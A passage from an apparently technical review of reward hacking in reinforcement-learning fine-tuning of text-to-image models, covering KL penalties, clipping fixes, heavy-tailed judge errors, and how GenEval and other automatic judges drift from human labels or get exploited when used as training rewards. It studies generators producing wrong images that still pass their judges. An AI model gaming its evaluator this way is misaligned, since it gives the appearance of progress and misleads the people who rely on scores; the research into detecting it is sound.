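| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

The run with β = 0.01 had the best HPSv3 score but the lowest GenEval score of the trained models. It also omitted the division by the standard deviation, but that change alone raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91 in the unpenalised run. Its GenEval score of 0.81 is probably not the limit for penalised training, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with a penalty by training for longer. With a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, He and colleagues' own penalised run rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200.

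A penalty can slow the learning of a correct skill, such as counting. In one experiment, accuracy after 2,000 steps of training on prompts for one to nine objects was 77% without a penalty, 56% with a penalty of β = 0.01 and 41% with β = 0.04. GARDO also reached 77%. On prompts for ten objects, which were not in the training set, GARDO scored 38%, compared with 28% for the unpenalised model and 1% for the base model.

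#### The gate

GARDO's gate compares the reward with two auxiliary judges, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each judge it calculates an image's win rate, the share of other images in the batch that score lower. The suspicion score is

$$U(x) = w_{\text{reward}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\bigr)$$

where *w* is the win rate. Only the images with the highest suspicion, at first the top 10%, incur the KL penalty. If average suspicion rises above its recent range, the gate widens by a tenth, and if it falls below that range, the gate narrows by a tenth. The auxiliary judges add nothing to the reward itself. This seems to be a better use of them than a sum. When He and colleagues trained instead on a weighted sum of a text-rendering reward and the two auxiliary scores, text accuracy improved much more slowly.

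The gate depends on disagreement, so it cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, as Afrin and Shihab proved for judges' scores in general. The win rates below are invented. All four images pass GenEval.

| Image | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and garbled | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Correct but plain | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Misbound, attractive, ImageReward doubtful | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
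| Misbound, attractive, ImageReward fooled | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The gate works as intended on the noisy picture. But the misbound image that every judge rates highly has a suspicion of zero, so the gate does not stop training from reinforcing it. Even when ImageReward ranks a misbound image low, the image's suspicion can remain below that of a plain, correct one, because the aesthetic predictor carries half the weight and does not take the prompt as input. And if the gate catches a misbound image, the penalty only pulls the generator back towards a reference model that may make the same error.

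#### The moving reference

GARDO replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, and at least every 100 steps. A run of 2,000 steps therefore replaces it at least about 20 times. This lets the generator keep improving, but nothing limits its total distance from the original base model.

Suppose the penalty applied to every image and training reached the optimum before each replacement. Every round would then multiply an image's probability by exp(*R*/β) again, and after *n* rounds the distribution would be proportional to

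$$\pi_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{nR(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the same as a single penalty of strength β/*n*. In the example above, training against the judge that scores misbound images 0.1 higher would produce 72% misbound images after one round at β = 1, 86% after ten and about 95% after twenty. Real training stops well short of the optimum in each round, so the drift should be slower, but the effect of a small, steady preference can still accumulate.

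#### The diversity term and the unseen metrics

The third part of GARDO rewards variety. A vision model, DINOv3, turns each image into a vector, and training multiplies the advantage of every above-average image by its distance from the nearest other image in the group. A near-duplicate therefore keeps only a small part of its advantage. Below-average images keep their negative advantage unchanged, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. The term raised diversity from 20.0 to 25.0, but it treats a misbound image that passes GenEval like a correct one.

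He and colleagues describe the five scores other than GenEval and text rendering as unseen metrics, but these are weak measures of binding because all of them are preference rewards or depend on CLIP. GARDO's gate also uses the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, so those two are not fully held out. CLIPScore, on which GARDO shows its clearest advantage, barely changes when colours are swapped. GARDO's GenEval score is evidence that it learned to satisfy GenEval, and He and colleagues do not break the score down by category. The results are good evidence that GARDO preserves image quality and variety at a high reward, but they do not show whether it misbinds less than the unpenalised model.

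### Limiting each update instead

GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one update can move the generator from its previous version. For each denoising step, training computes the ratio of the step's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated the image. Once the ratio for a good image rises above 1 + ε, or the ratio for a bad image falls below 1 − ε, that step stops contributing to the update.

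Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that half of this mechanism fails in flow-matching models. The logarithm of the ratio has an average of

$$-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2\Delta t}$$

where Δμ is the change in the step's predicted result and σ²Δ*t* is the variance of its added noise. The average ratio is therefore below 1, and steps leading to good images almost never reach the upper limit. In the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, clipping at the upper limit never occurred. Training could keep reinforcing whatever the judge overrated.

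Their correction adds the missing quantity back and rescales the result so that it varies equally at every step. They also balance the size of the updates, which had varied about twentyfold between steps. After about 1,900 steps of training on GenEval without a KL penalty, the corrected version scored 0.95 and the ordinary one 0.94. The average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the base model scores 1, was 0.89 with the correction and 0.84 without it. On FLUX.1-dev, the corrected version scored 0.81 on GenEval and the ordinary one 0.80, while the same average was 1.02 with the correction and 0.88 without it.

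The supplement to the conference version of *GRPO-Guard* (2026) compares the paper's correction with a KL penalty of 0.04, using only the text-rendering task. The penalty substantially slowed ordinary Flow-GRPO, while the correction gave faster training and higher image quality. Adding the correction to the penalty also worked better than the penalty alone. The two restraints can complement each other, since clipping limits how fast the model changes and the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the base model.

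The results most relevant to binding come from training on rewards unrelated to it. Wang and colleagues found that training on text rendering lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52 with ordinary clipping, but the score was 0.65 with the correction. He and colleagues observed the same fall to 0.52 without a penalty, and a score of 0.64 with a penalty weight of β = 0.01. Staying near the base model can therefore protect a skill that the reward doesn't measure, but only to the extent that the base model already had it.

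Training on PickScore raised GenEval to 0.67 with ordinary clipping and 0.70 with the correction. But GenEval fell by 0.11 in Kim and Cho's PickScore run, so the effect of a preference reward on composition must depend heavily on how training proceeds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping cannot repair a flaw in the reward model. If a judge gives a swapped image the higher score, the correction only slows the generator's movement towards that image.

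### Preference rewards that raised GenEval accuracy

Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, report category scores for a generator that never trained on GenEval. Their method, SERF, requires a reward whose gradient shows how a small change to the image would raise the score. It generates a finished image *x*₁, computes the gradient there, and then adds noise to produce partly noisy versions *x*ₜ. For each of these, training minimises

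$$\bigl\lVert v_\theta(x_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \nabla R(x_1)\bigr\rVert^2$$

where the two velocities come from the tuned model and the base model. The target is always the base model's velocity plus a push from the reward, so the penalty is part of the target itself. If the reward gradient were zero, the generator would return to the base model. Passaro and colleagues derive this loss from the KL-penalised objective. They train more often on the less noisy versions, and they drop the extra weighting of noise levels that follows from KL. In a comparison using PickScore, that weighting generally gave less variety and moved the images further from the base model's at similar rewards.

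Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore or HPSv2.1 and compared SERF with four other gradient-based methods. DRaFT-LV follows the reward gradient through the last generation step. VGG-Flow trains an extra network to correct a rough estimate of the gradient. Adjoint Matching carries the gradient back along the whole generation path, while Reward Score Matching (RSM) applies the finished image's gradient at points along that path. They tested each model on 200 GenEval prompts, with 16 images per prompt and three training runs per method.

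| Method | Restraint | Binding, PickScore | All six tasks, PickScore | Binding, HPSv2.1 | All six tasks, HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 51.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% | 63.3% |
| DRaFT-LV | learning rate only | 33.1% | 56.1% | 44.3% | 60.5% |
| VGG-Flow | cost for changing the velocity | 52.3% | 63.2% | 48.1% | 62.7% |
| Adjoint Matching | KL divergence over the whole path | **63.9%** | **70.8%** | 45.1% | 60.8% |
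| RSM | target built from base model and reward gradient | 55.5% | 64.9% | 51.5% | 63.1% |
| SERF | squared distance from base velocity | 61.8% | 69.0% | **57.1%** | **67.4%** |

DRaFT-LV, the only method with nothing built in to keep it close to the base model, did worst on both totals. Adjoint Matching, which has the most direct KL penalty, scored best after PickScore training but below the base model after HPSv2.1 training, so the penalty alone cannot explain the ranking. The methods also differ in how they estimate the gradient, and Passaro and colleagues report no run of SERF without its reference term.

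SERF's gain of 5 to 10 points on binding is surprising, because both rewards are CLIP models that barely detect swapped colours. GenEval's other categories suggest an explanation. With PickScore training, the pass rate for drawing two objects rose from 79% to 85%, and the rate for drawing a single object in the right colour rose from 78% to 83%. If drawing both objects and colouring each one correctly were independent events with these rates, binding accuracy would rise from 48% (0.79 × 0.78²) to 58% (0.85 × 0.83²), which matches the measured gain of 10 points. For HPSv2.1, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7 points, and the measured gain was 5.

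The gain does not require any improvement in keeping two objects' colours apart, because more of the requested objects appeared and single objects more often had the right colour. Some of the colour gain might also reflect shared errors, since GenEval uses CLIP to name colours. DRaFT-LV's fall to 33% likewise does not require colours to be kept apart less well, because its accuracy on single coloured objects dropped from 78% to 59%, and a lone object cannot take another object's colour.

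Passaro and colleagues also measured how far each model's velocity had moved. At similar HPSv2.1 rewards, SERF had moved less than DRaFT-LV, VGG-Flow and RSM. The researchers chose checkpoints at reward levels without pronounced reward hacking, so the GenEval results describe moderate training and don't show what would happen if training pushed either preference reward much further.

### When a judge's errors have heavy tails

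So far the penalty has at least limited the damage from a wrong judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail even at this. They write the judge's score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the real quality and *X* is the error. The outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

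$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

When errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can achieve an arbitrarily high expected score while its KL divergence from the base model stays arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by very occasionally producing an output with an enormous error. If it raises the probability of such an output from *q* to a small value α, the divergence is approximately α log(α/*q*).

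If errors above *x* occur with probability 1/*x*², an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds about 1 to the expected score and requires a divergence of 0.001 × log 1,000, or about 0.007. With errors of a million, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.00001. Under an exponential tail, where errors above *x* have probability e⁻ˣ, gaining 1 from errors of 1,000 requires a divergence of about 0.99, and using larger errors does not reduce it.

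In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the generator's outputs stay the same, so real quality is no better than the base model's even though the expected score is huge. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises real quality without limit.

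The catastrophic case is unlikely with most of the judges here, because a bounded reward prevents it, and GenEval's verdicts and the probability of a "Yes" cannot exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues did not test image judges, but they examined two reward models for text, using random sequences, ordinary generated answers and a search for inputs with extreme scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed. A language model that produced the best input from the search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, at a divergence of about 13.

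Misbinding is harmful even when the judge's errors have no heavy tail. In the worked example, an error of only 0.1 is enough to cause harm. The reassuring theorem does not cover misbinding because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, and a judge that systematically prefers swapped colours makes its errors exactly where the binding is wrong.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start with a reward that correlates with true quality on the base model's outputs, and define reward hacking as optimising that reward until true quality falls below the base model's. A tuned generator that still misbinds 70% of the time does not meet this definition, because the base model was no better. A judge that cannot detect misbinding also fails the starting condition for binding, because its scores do not correlate with correct colours.

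Their penalty compares how often the two models reach each state, which for an image generator would include the partly denoised and finished pictures, and it replaces KL with the χ² divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1$$

Squaring the probability heavily penalises rare extremes. In the example with the 1/*x*² tail, raising a one-in-a-million output to one in a thousand incurs a penalty of about 1, instead of 0.007 under KL, and moving to more extreme errors no longer reduces the penalty. Squaring makes matters worse when the error is common. If the base model misbinds 70% of the time, a generator that always misbinds has a χ² divergence of 1/0.7 − 1, or 0.43, and one that always binds correctly has a divergence of 1/0.3 − 1, or 2.33. The penalty for correct binding is therefore more than five times the penalty for complete misbinding,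 compared with just over three times under KL.

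## GenEval as a held-out test and as a training reward

A penalty cannot teach correct binding, so binding depends largely on the reward, and GenEval is an obvious candidate. It was designed to test finished generators, but researchers now also train generators to score well on it, which changes what a high score means.

### Checking a red cup and a green bowl

For the prompt "a photo of a red cup and a green bowl", GenEval first runs Mask2Former, a detector trained to recognise the 80 kinds of object labelled in the COCO photographs. Mask2Former outlines each cup and bowl it detects and gives each detection a confidence score, and GenEval keeps those above 0.3. GenEval then crops the image to the cup and paints everything outside its outline grey. CLIP compares this crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red cup", one for each of ten colours, and GenEval assigns the cup the colour in the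 closest match. It classifies the bowl's colour in the same way. The image passes only if the detector finds both objects, the cup is classified as red and the bowl is classified as green.

This catches misbindings that a score for the whole image tends to miss. If the generator swaps the colours, the crop of the cup contains no red, so the image fails. A white cup on a red tablecloth fails too, because the tablecloth lies outside the cup's outline.

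Ghosh and colleagues measured how much each step improves CLIP's agreement with human annotators on binding prompts, using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With the whole image as input, kappa was 0.01. Cropping alone raised it to 0.33, the grey background alone to 0.47 and both together to 0.49. Kappa between annotators was 0.65.

Plain CLIPScore also reached 0.47 after the researchers tuned its pass mark to this task, probably because it detected missing objects, which were common in 2023, rather than swapped colours. Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the generators in the study, drew both objects for only 51% of GenEval's two-object prompts. Agreement measured on such images is weak evidence of how well a judge detects swaps.

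GenEval can still pass several kinds of wrong image. CLIP assigns only one colour per object, so a cup with a red body and a green handle will probably count as red. The ten colours do not include grey, because grey fills the background, so CLIP must label a grey bowl as another colour, possibly green. Outlines sometimes include what shows through gaps in an object, so a white wire bowl full of green apples might pass as green. If the cup and the bowl merge into one vessel, red at one end and green at the other, the detector may still report one of each.

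Another gap is that GenEval sets no upper limit on copies of an object outside the counting task. Ghosh and colleagues note that an image of three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop". By the same rule, an image of a red cup, a green cup and a green bowl can pass for "a photo of a red cup and a green bowl", although the bowl's colour has spread to a cup.

### From test to training reward

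GenEval soon became a standard test. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven prominent papers that used it as a main evaluation, from Stable Diffusion 3 to Qwen-Image. Training data then began to resemble the test. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) found that 7,000 image-text pairs in the BLIP3o-60k training set nearly duplicate GenEval's prompt templates. Removing them lowered a fine-tuned model's GenEval score from 84.95 to 80.88. Some of that drop may reflect a loss of real skill, since pictures of two coloured objects can also teach binding.

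Liu and colleagues used GenEval's official pipeline as the reward. They generated training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that only reversed the order of the objects. Of every 17 training prompts, three concerned binding, seven position and five counting.

The reward also gives partial credit. On colour prompts, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right colours. An image that swaps the colours of a cup and a bowl therefore still earns the part for object count. If the other images in its GRPO group lack the bowl, training reinforces the image with the swapped colours.

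Others adopted the same setup. *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) takes its training prompts from Liu and colleagues, classes GenEval as a "verifiable" reward and also uses it for evaluation. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that score 0.95 to 0.97 on GenEval.

Removing duplicate prompts stops a generator from memorising the test, but the judge is still the one it trained on. Let *c* be the share of images that people call correct, *f* the share of correct images that GenEval fails, and *p* the share of wrong images that it passes. Then

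$$\text{score} = c(1-f) + (1-c)\,p$$

Training can raise the score by making more images correct, by making correct images easier for the detector to recognise, or by producing wrong images that pass. Suppose 70% of a generator's images are correct (*c* = 0.70), and GenEval rejects 15% of the correct ones (*f* = 0.15) and passes 10% of the wrong ones (*p* = 0.10), which gives a score of 0.625. A later score of 0.95 could mean that 96% of its images are correct, or that 85% are correct and GenEval passes most of the wrong ones. It would be implausible for GenEval to pass that many wrong images if they were ordinary ones, but training rewards the generator for producing wrong images that pass.

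The score alone cannot distinguish these cases. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* found that a detector-based judge similar to GenEval missed more correct images from the base model than from a generator trained on GenEval. GenEval is still a held-out judge for generators trained on PickScore, such as the ones Passaro and colleagues tested.

### How far GenEval moved from human judgement

GenEval can become less accurate even for generators that never trained on it. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, where the judge stays fixed while the images change. They generated one image for each of the 553 prompts with each of eight generators. For the six generators designed to use longer, more detailed prompts, they also generated images from expanded versions. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided. This gave 23,226 annotations. The annotators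 also answered a separate question about image quality, which helped them avoid confusing quality with prompt match. The table gives the results for the original prompts.

| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Human minus GenEval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2 |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7 |
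| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 18 |

Bagel scores 3 points higher than Gemini on GenEval but 5 points lower in human ratings. With the longer prompts, people scored the four newest generators at about 95% or more, leaving little room for improvement.

The difference in the last column equals *cf* − (1 − *c*)*p*, which is false failures minus false passes. These can cancel, so the judge can be inaccurate even when the difference is small. For Gemini, the figures imply that GenEval failed between 19% and 26% of the correct images, depending on how many wrong ones it passed.

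Kamath and colleagues trace the drift to the detector. COCO's photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector misidentified a table generated by Bagel as a bench. It also labelled a correctly placed toothbrush above a bus as a bird. Both images failed the test even though they contained the objects the detector missed. Using such a detector as a reward would push a generator towards images that look like COCO photographs. The researchers do not break the drift down by task, so it is unclear from their study whether GenEval now passes more or fewer misbound images than it did in 2023.

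### GenEval 2 and scoring by separate questions

To replace GenEval, Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 prompts from templates. The prompts use 40 objects, half of them outside COCO, and 18 attributes, including materials and patterns as well as colours. They also use nine relations, six of them positions and three of them verbs such as "chasing". Each prompt has three to ten parts, each of which is an object, attribute, relation or number. For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven parts.

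For half of the benchmark, a human annotator marked each part of an image as right or wrong. The table shows the results for the four newest generators in the study, released in 2024 and 2025, using prompts that were not rewritten.

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 55.6% | 37.0% | 44.4% | 15.3% |
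| Bagel | 92.9% | 75.9% | 55.6% | 50.6% | 57.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% | 60.2% | 71.1% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 86.7% | 31.0% |

Qwen-Image and Gemini almost never omitted an object, so missing objects cannot explain most of their attribute errors. Kamath and colleagues trace many of these errors to prompts that give different attributes to different objects, which suggests misbinding, but they do not count such errors. Others may come from unusual requests, such as a metal croissant that the generator draws as an ordinary one.

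Whole prompts score low mostly because they have many parts. Gemini got 84.4% of all parts right. If its errors were independent, it would get 60% of three-part prompts and 18% of ten-part prompts entirely right. It got 58% and 4%, so each part seems to become harder when the prompt has many others.

The automatic judge for GenEval 2, Soft-TIFA, develops an idea from *TIFA* (2023), which scores an image by asking a vision-language model separate questions about it. In *TIFA* a language model writes the questions and may overlook part of a long prompt. Soft-TIFA makes one question for every part from the same templates as the prompts. It also uses the probability *p*ᵢ that the vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives to the right answer, instead of counting answers as right or wrong. It then takes one of two averages over the *N* parts:

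$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Bigr)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates how many parts of the prompt are right, and the geometric mean (GM) estimates how often the whole prompt is right. If the cup and the bowl have swapped colours, and the model gives 0.99 to each object being present and 0.01 to each requested colour, the arithmetic mean is 0.50 and the geometric mean is 0.10. The colour questions name the object ("What color is the cup?"), so the model can't answer them just by recognising that red and green are both present.

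Soft-TIFA agreed with people slightly better than its rivals did. Its geometric mean ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for *TIFA*'s method, all using the same model. The researchers also tried three Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. With VQAScore, each model agreed less with people on images from generators released after it. The decline was smaller with Soft-TIFA, so asking separate questions may slow this drift.

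The new scores still differ from human judgements. Gemini's geometric mean was 44.6%, although people accepted only 31.0% of its images. Part of the gap arises because a failed image still gets a partial score, such as the 0.10 for the swapped cup and bowl. The judge was far too strict on verbs, giving the four newest generators an average of 31.4 where people gave 65.0.

Errors on separate questions can also add up. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* asked a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, whether images contained exactly two objects, exactly three, and so on. The model answered 97% of the questions correctly, but got every answer right for only 90% of the images. In the same study, splitting a question about position into parts raised one weak judge's agreement with people from 75% to 91%, but barely helped another weak judge or three judges that already agreed with people about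 95% of the time.

### Which judges suit which prompts

The best judge also depends on the kind of prompt. Kasaei and colleagues compared the scores of twelve judges with human ratings of 2,400 images in the eight categories of T2I-CompBench++. The table shows the judge with the highest rank correlation in each category, next to the benchmark's own BLIP-VQA. DSG, another question-based judge, first turns the prompt into a graph of objects and relations.

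| Category | Best judge | Its correlation | BLIP-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Texture | ImageReward | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Position in the picture | VQAScore | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Position in depth | DSG | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Other relations | HPS | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Counting | TIFA | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.64 | 0.37 |

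A judge can do well on one kind of binding and poorly on another. TIFA is second best on colour, at 0.68, but scores only 0.34 on shape. No judge does well on shape, so an improvement there is weaker evidence than the same improvement in colour. With about 300 images per category, small differences between judges could be chance. The images also come from old generators, so the ranking may have drifted, as GenEval did.

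### Judges that reverse a comparison

An inaccurate judge could still rank generators correctly if it misjudged them all equally. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* tested this on counting prompts, using five open vision-language models and four ways of questioning each. People accepted 92.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-2512 and 66.6% of those from FLUX.2-dev. All 20 combinations of model and questioning method underestimated this 25.4-point gap, by 7.5 to 25.0 points.

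The order changed with a third generator. People accepted 71.3% of the images from Z-Image, 4.7 points more than from FLUX.2-dev. One of the judges, Qwen3.5-4B, scored FLUX.2-dev 3.1 to 6.4 points higher than Z-Image under every question format the researchers used.

The reversal depends on traffic lights. FLUX.2-dev often drew several signal heads on one pole, which broke the annotators' rule of one head per pole, and the judge passed many of these images. Without the traffic lights, people also ranked FLUX.2-dev above Z-Image, so the reversal is not evidence that judges' rankings are usually wrong. On a set of GenEval's position prompts, no judge reversed the order of Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. But the traffic lights show how a reversal happens, because a judge that overlooks an error favours the generator that makes it most often. Likewise, a judge that can't detect swapped colours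 would favour a generator that often swaps them.

Averages can hide such errors. One detector's overall pass rate was within 5 points of the human rate, but its kappa was 0.02, meaning it agreed with human raters on individual images barely more often than expected by chance. It underrated phones by 17.5 points and chairs by 10.8, and overrated traffic lights by 42.2.

The software used to run a judge can also affect its results. Adding labelled example images lowered one judge's kappa from 0.69 to 0.33 when the program placed the images apart from their labels, but did no harm with programs that kept them together. The study recommends that humans check how far the judge distorts each comparison. If the distortion could exceed the error that the comparison can tolerate, the result should count as unresolved.

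### Keeping a test or replacing it

From Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the GenEval score rose by 31 points and the human score by 51, so GenEval's fixed judge did not capture about two fifths of the progress. This weakens the usual argument for keeping a test fixed, which is that scores from different years remain comparable.

Replacing the test restores accuracy, but GenEval 2 scores can't be compared with old GenEval scores. One compromise is to keep the old prompts and images and rescore them whenever the judge changes. Old and new generators are then scored by the same judge, and a sample labelled by people shows how far that judge has drifted from human judgement. Kamath and colleagues recommend such audits and prefer open models as judges, because companies can change or withdraw closed ones, which makes old results hard to reproduce. The audits cost little compared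 with training a generator. Ghosh and colleagues paid $3,600 for 6,000 annotations, and at that rate the 23,226 in the drift study would cost about $14,000.

Testing a GenEval-trained generator on new prompts shows whether its skills extend to new objects and combinations, but images that exploit the judge's errors will still pass if the judge stays the same. A new judge can expose those errors if it does not share them.

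*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) partly follows this approach. It reports GenEval 2 scores from the official judge and from a second judge, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. But the two judges may still share errors. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* notes that a smaller InternVL3.5 model is built on a language model from the Qwen3 family, which also includes the official judge.

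## Held-out judges compared with human labels

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Salil Bhatnagar of Bosch Research India compared two held-out judges with people on the same images. The judges skewed the comparison between a trained generator and best-of-N in opposite directions.

### One trained-model image against the best of sixteen

Bhatnagar wanted to know how many images from a base model are worth one image from a model tuned by reinforcement learning. The base model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the tuned model was its public Flow-GRPO version, trained on GenEval with a KL penalty. For best-of-16, the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B picked the image. It scored images as VQAScore does, using one question about the whole prompt.

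The 398 test prompts use GenEval's templates, and 258 of them combine familiar objects in harder ways than the training prompts did, for example by giving each of three objects its own colour. The other 140 use everyday objects that GenEval's detector cannot recognise.

One held-out judge, the detector judge, was built like the training reward. It applies GenEval's rules and CLIP colour classifier to objects located by OWLv2, a detector not used in training. The other, the vision-language judge Qwen3-VL-8B, was more like the picker. It answers separate questions about each object, count, colour and position.

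Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar committed a time-stamped plan to a private repository. It fixed the picker and its question, the number of candidates, the base model's settings, the judges' thresholds and a single main test, in which an image counted as correct only if both judges passed it. On that test, best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts, and a single image from the trained model was correct for 68.0%. But the result depended on the judge, since best-of-16 scored 9.6 points below the trained model with the detector judge alone and 2.0 points above it with the vision-language judge alone.

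Bhatnagar therefore asked people to judge one picked image and one trained-model image for every prompt. The original plan did not include this check, so Bhatnagar treats it as exploratory. For a second check, Bhatnagar fixed the plan before drawing a new random sample of images.

Three people, none of them an author, made 6,371 labels across the whole study. They marked statements such as "the laptop is green" true or false without being told which model had made the image. An image counted as correct only if every statement about it was true.

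### The judges' errors in opposite directions

The table gives the share of correct images in the first check, and the difference between best-of-16 and the trained model in both checks. A negative difference means the trained model was better.

| Judged by | Best-of-16 | Trained model | Difference, in points | Difference in second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | −6.5 |
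| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Both judges must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 | −10.1 |

The 95% interval for the human difference ran from −10.3 to −0.8 in the first check and from −11.1 to −2.0 in the second. Averaged over the two checks, the detector judge overestimated the trained model's lead by 4.5 points, and the vision-language judge underestimated it by 8.0 points. The evidence for the vision-language judge's error is stronger, because the detector judge's error in the second check could be due to chance.

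The labels seem reliable. Two researchers who work on vision-language models made nearly all of them, and in the first check they agreed on 98 of the 100 images that both labelled. But most images have only one label, and the two checks are not fully independent because they share their prompts and many of their images. GenEval's wording may favour a generator trained on it, and the checks against human labels cover only one base model.

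The overall difference also depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The trained model's lead came entirely from the 79 prompts that specify a position, such as one object left of another. On the other 319 prompts, people put best-of-16 ahead by 2.2 points in the first check and 1.6 in the second, and neither lead is clearly different from zero.

### Correct colours that the detector judge rejected

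A judge can distort a comparison by rejecting more of one model's correct images or by accepting more of the other's wrong ones. The next table shows how often each judge passed images that people had labelled correct or wrong in the first check. It includes two vision-language judges that Bhatnagar added later, Idefics3-8B and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

| Judge | Correct, picked | Correct, trained model | Wrong, picked | Wrong, trained model |
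|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector judge | 78.9% | 89.7% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.0% | 95.0% | 34.7% | 18.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 86.4% | 92.1% | 32.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 90.7% | 94.4% | 33.1% | 14.6% |
| Detector judge and Qwen3-VL-8B must both pass | 77.9% | 87.4% | 11.0% | 7.3% |

The detector judge rejected about one in five of the correct images picked by best-of-16, but only one in ten of the correct images from the trained model. If it had passed 89.7% of the correct images from both, it would have put best-of-16 about 3 points behind the trained model instead of 10.8.

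Most of this unevenness comes from colour. On the 167 prompts that ask for a colour, the detector judge passed 60.7% of correct picked images and 81.8% of correct trained-model images. On the other prompts, the two rates differed by less than 5 points. Crowded scenes are an unlikely cause, because on prompts for three objects without colours the judge passed 94.1% of the correct images from both models. Object size doesn't explain it either, because larger objects are easier to detect and the trained model drew smaller ones.

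The bias may come from the CLIP colour classifier, which the detector judge shares with the training reward. Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a similar model trained elsewhere, and kept the rest of the judge unchanged. On the colour prompts, the gap between the two pass rates fell from 22.8 to 20.6 points in the first check and from 23.1 to 12.6 in the second. The shared classifier therefore explains at most part of the bias.

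The remainder may come from the method of cutting out each object and naming its colour. Bhatnagar suggests, but did not test, that the trained model learned to draw colours that such checks identify easily. The two smaller vision-language judges, which are given the whole picture, were not clearly uneven on colour prompts, but the larger one was uneven by about 8 points.

GenEval has the same bias. On the 258 prompts with familiar objects, the official GenEval program and the version used as the training reward passed 56% to 70% of the correct images picked by best-of-16, but 81% to 86% of the correct images from the trained model. By their scores, best-of-16 trailed the trained model by 10 to 17 points, compared with 6 to 7 points by human labels. Of all the judges, the training reward had the largest difference between the two pass rates.

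### Wrong images that the vision-language judge accepted

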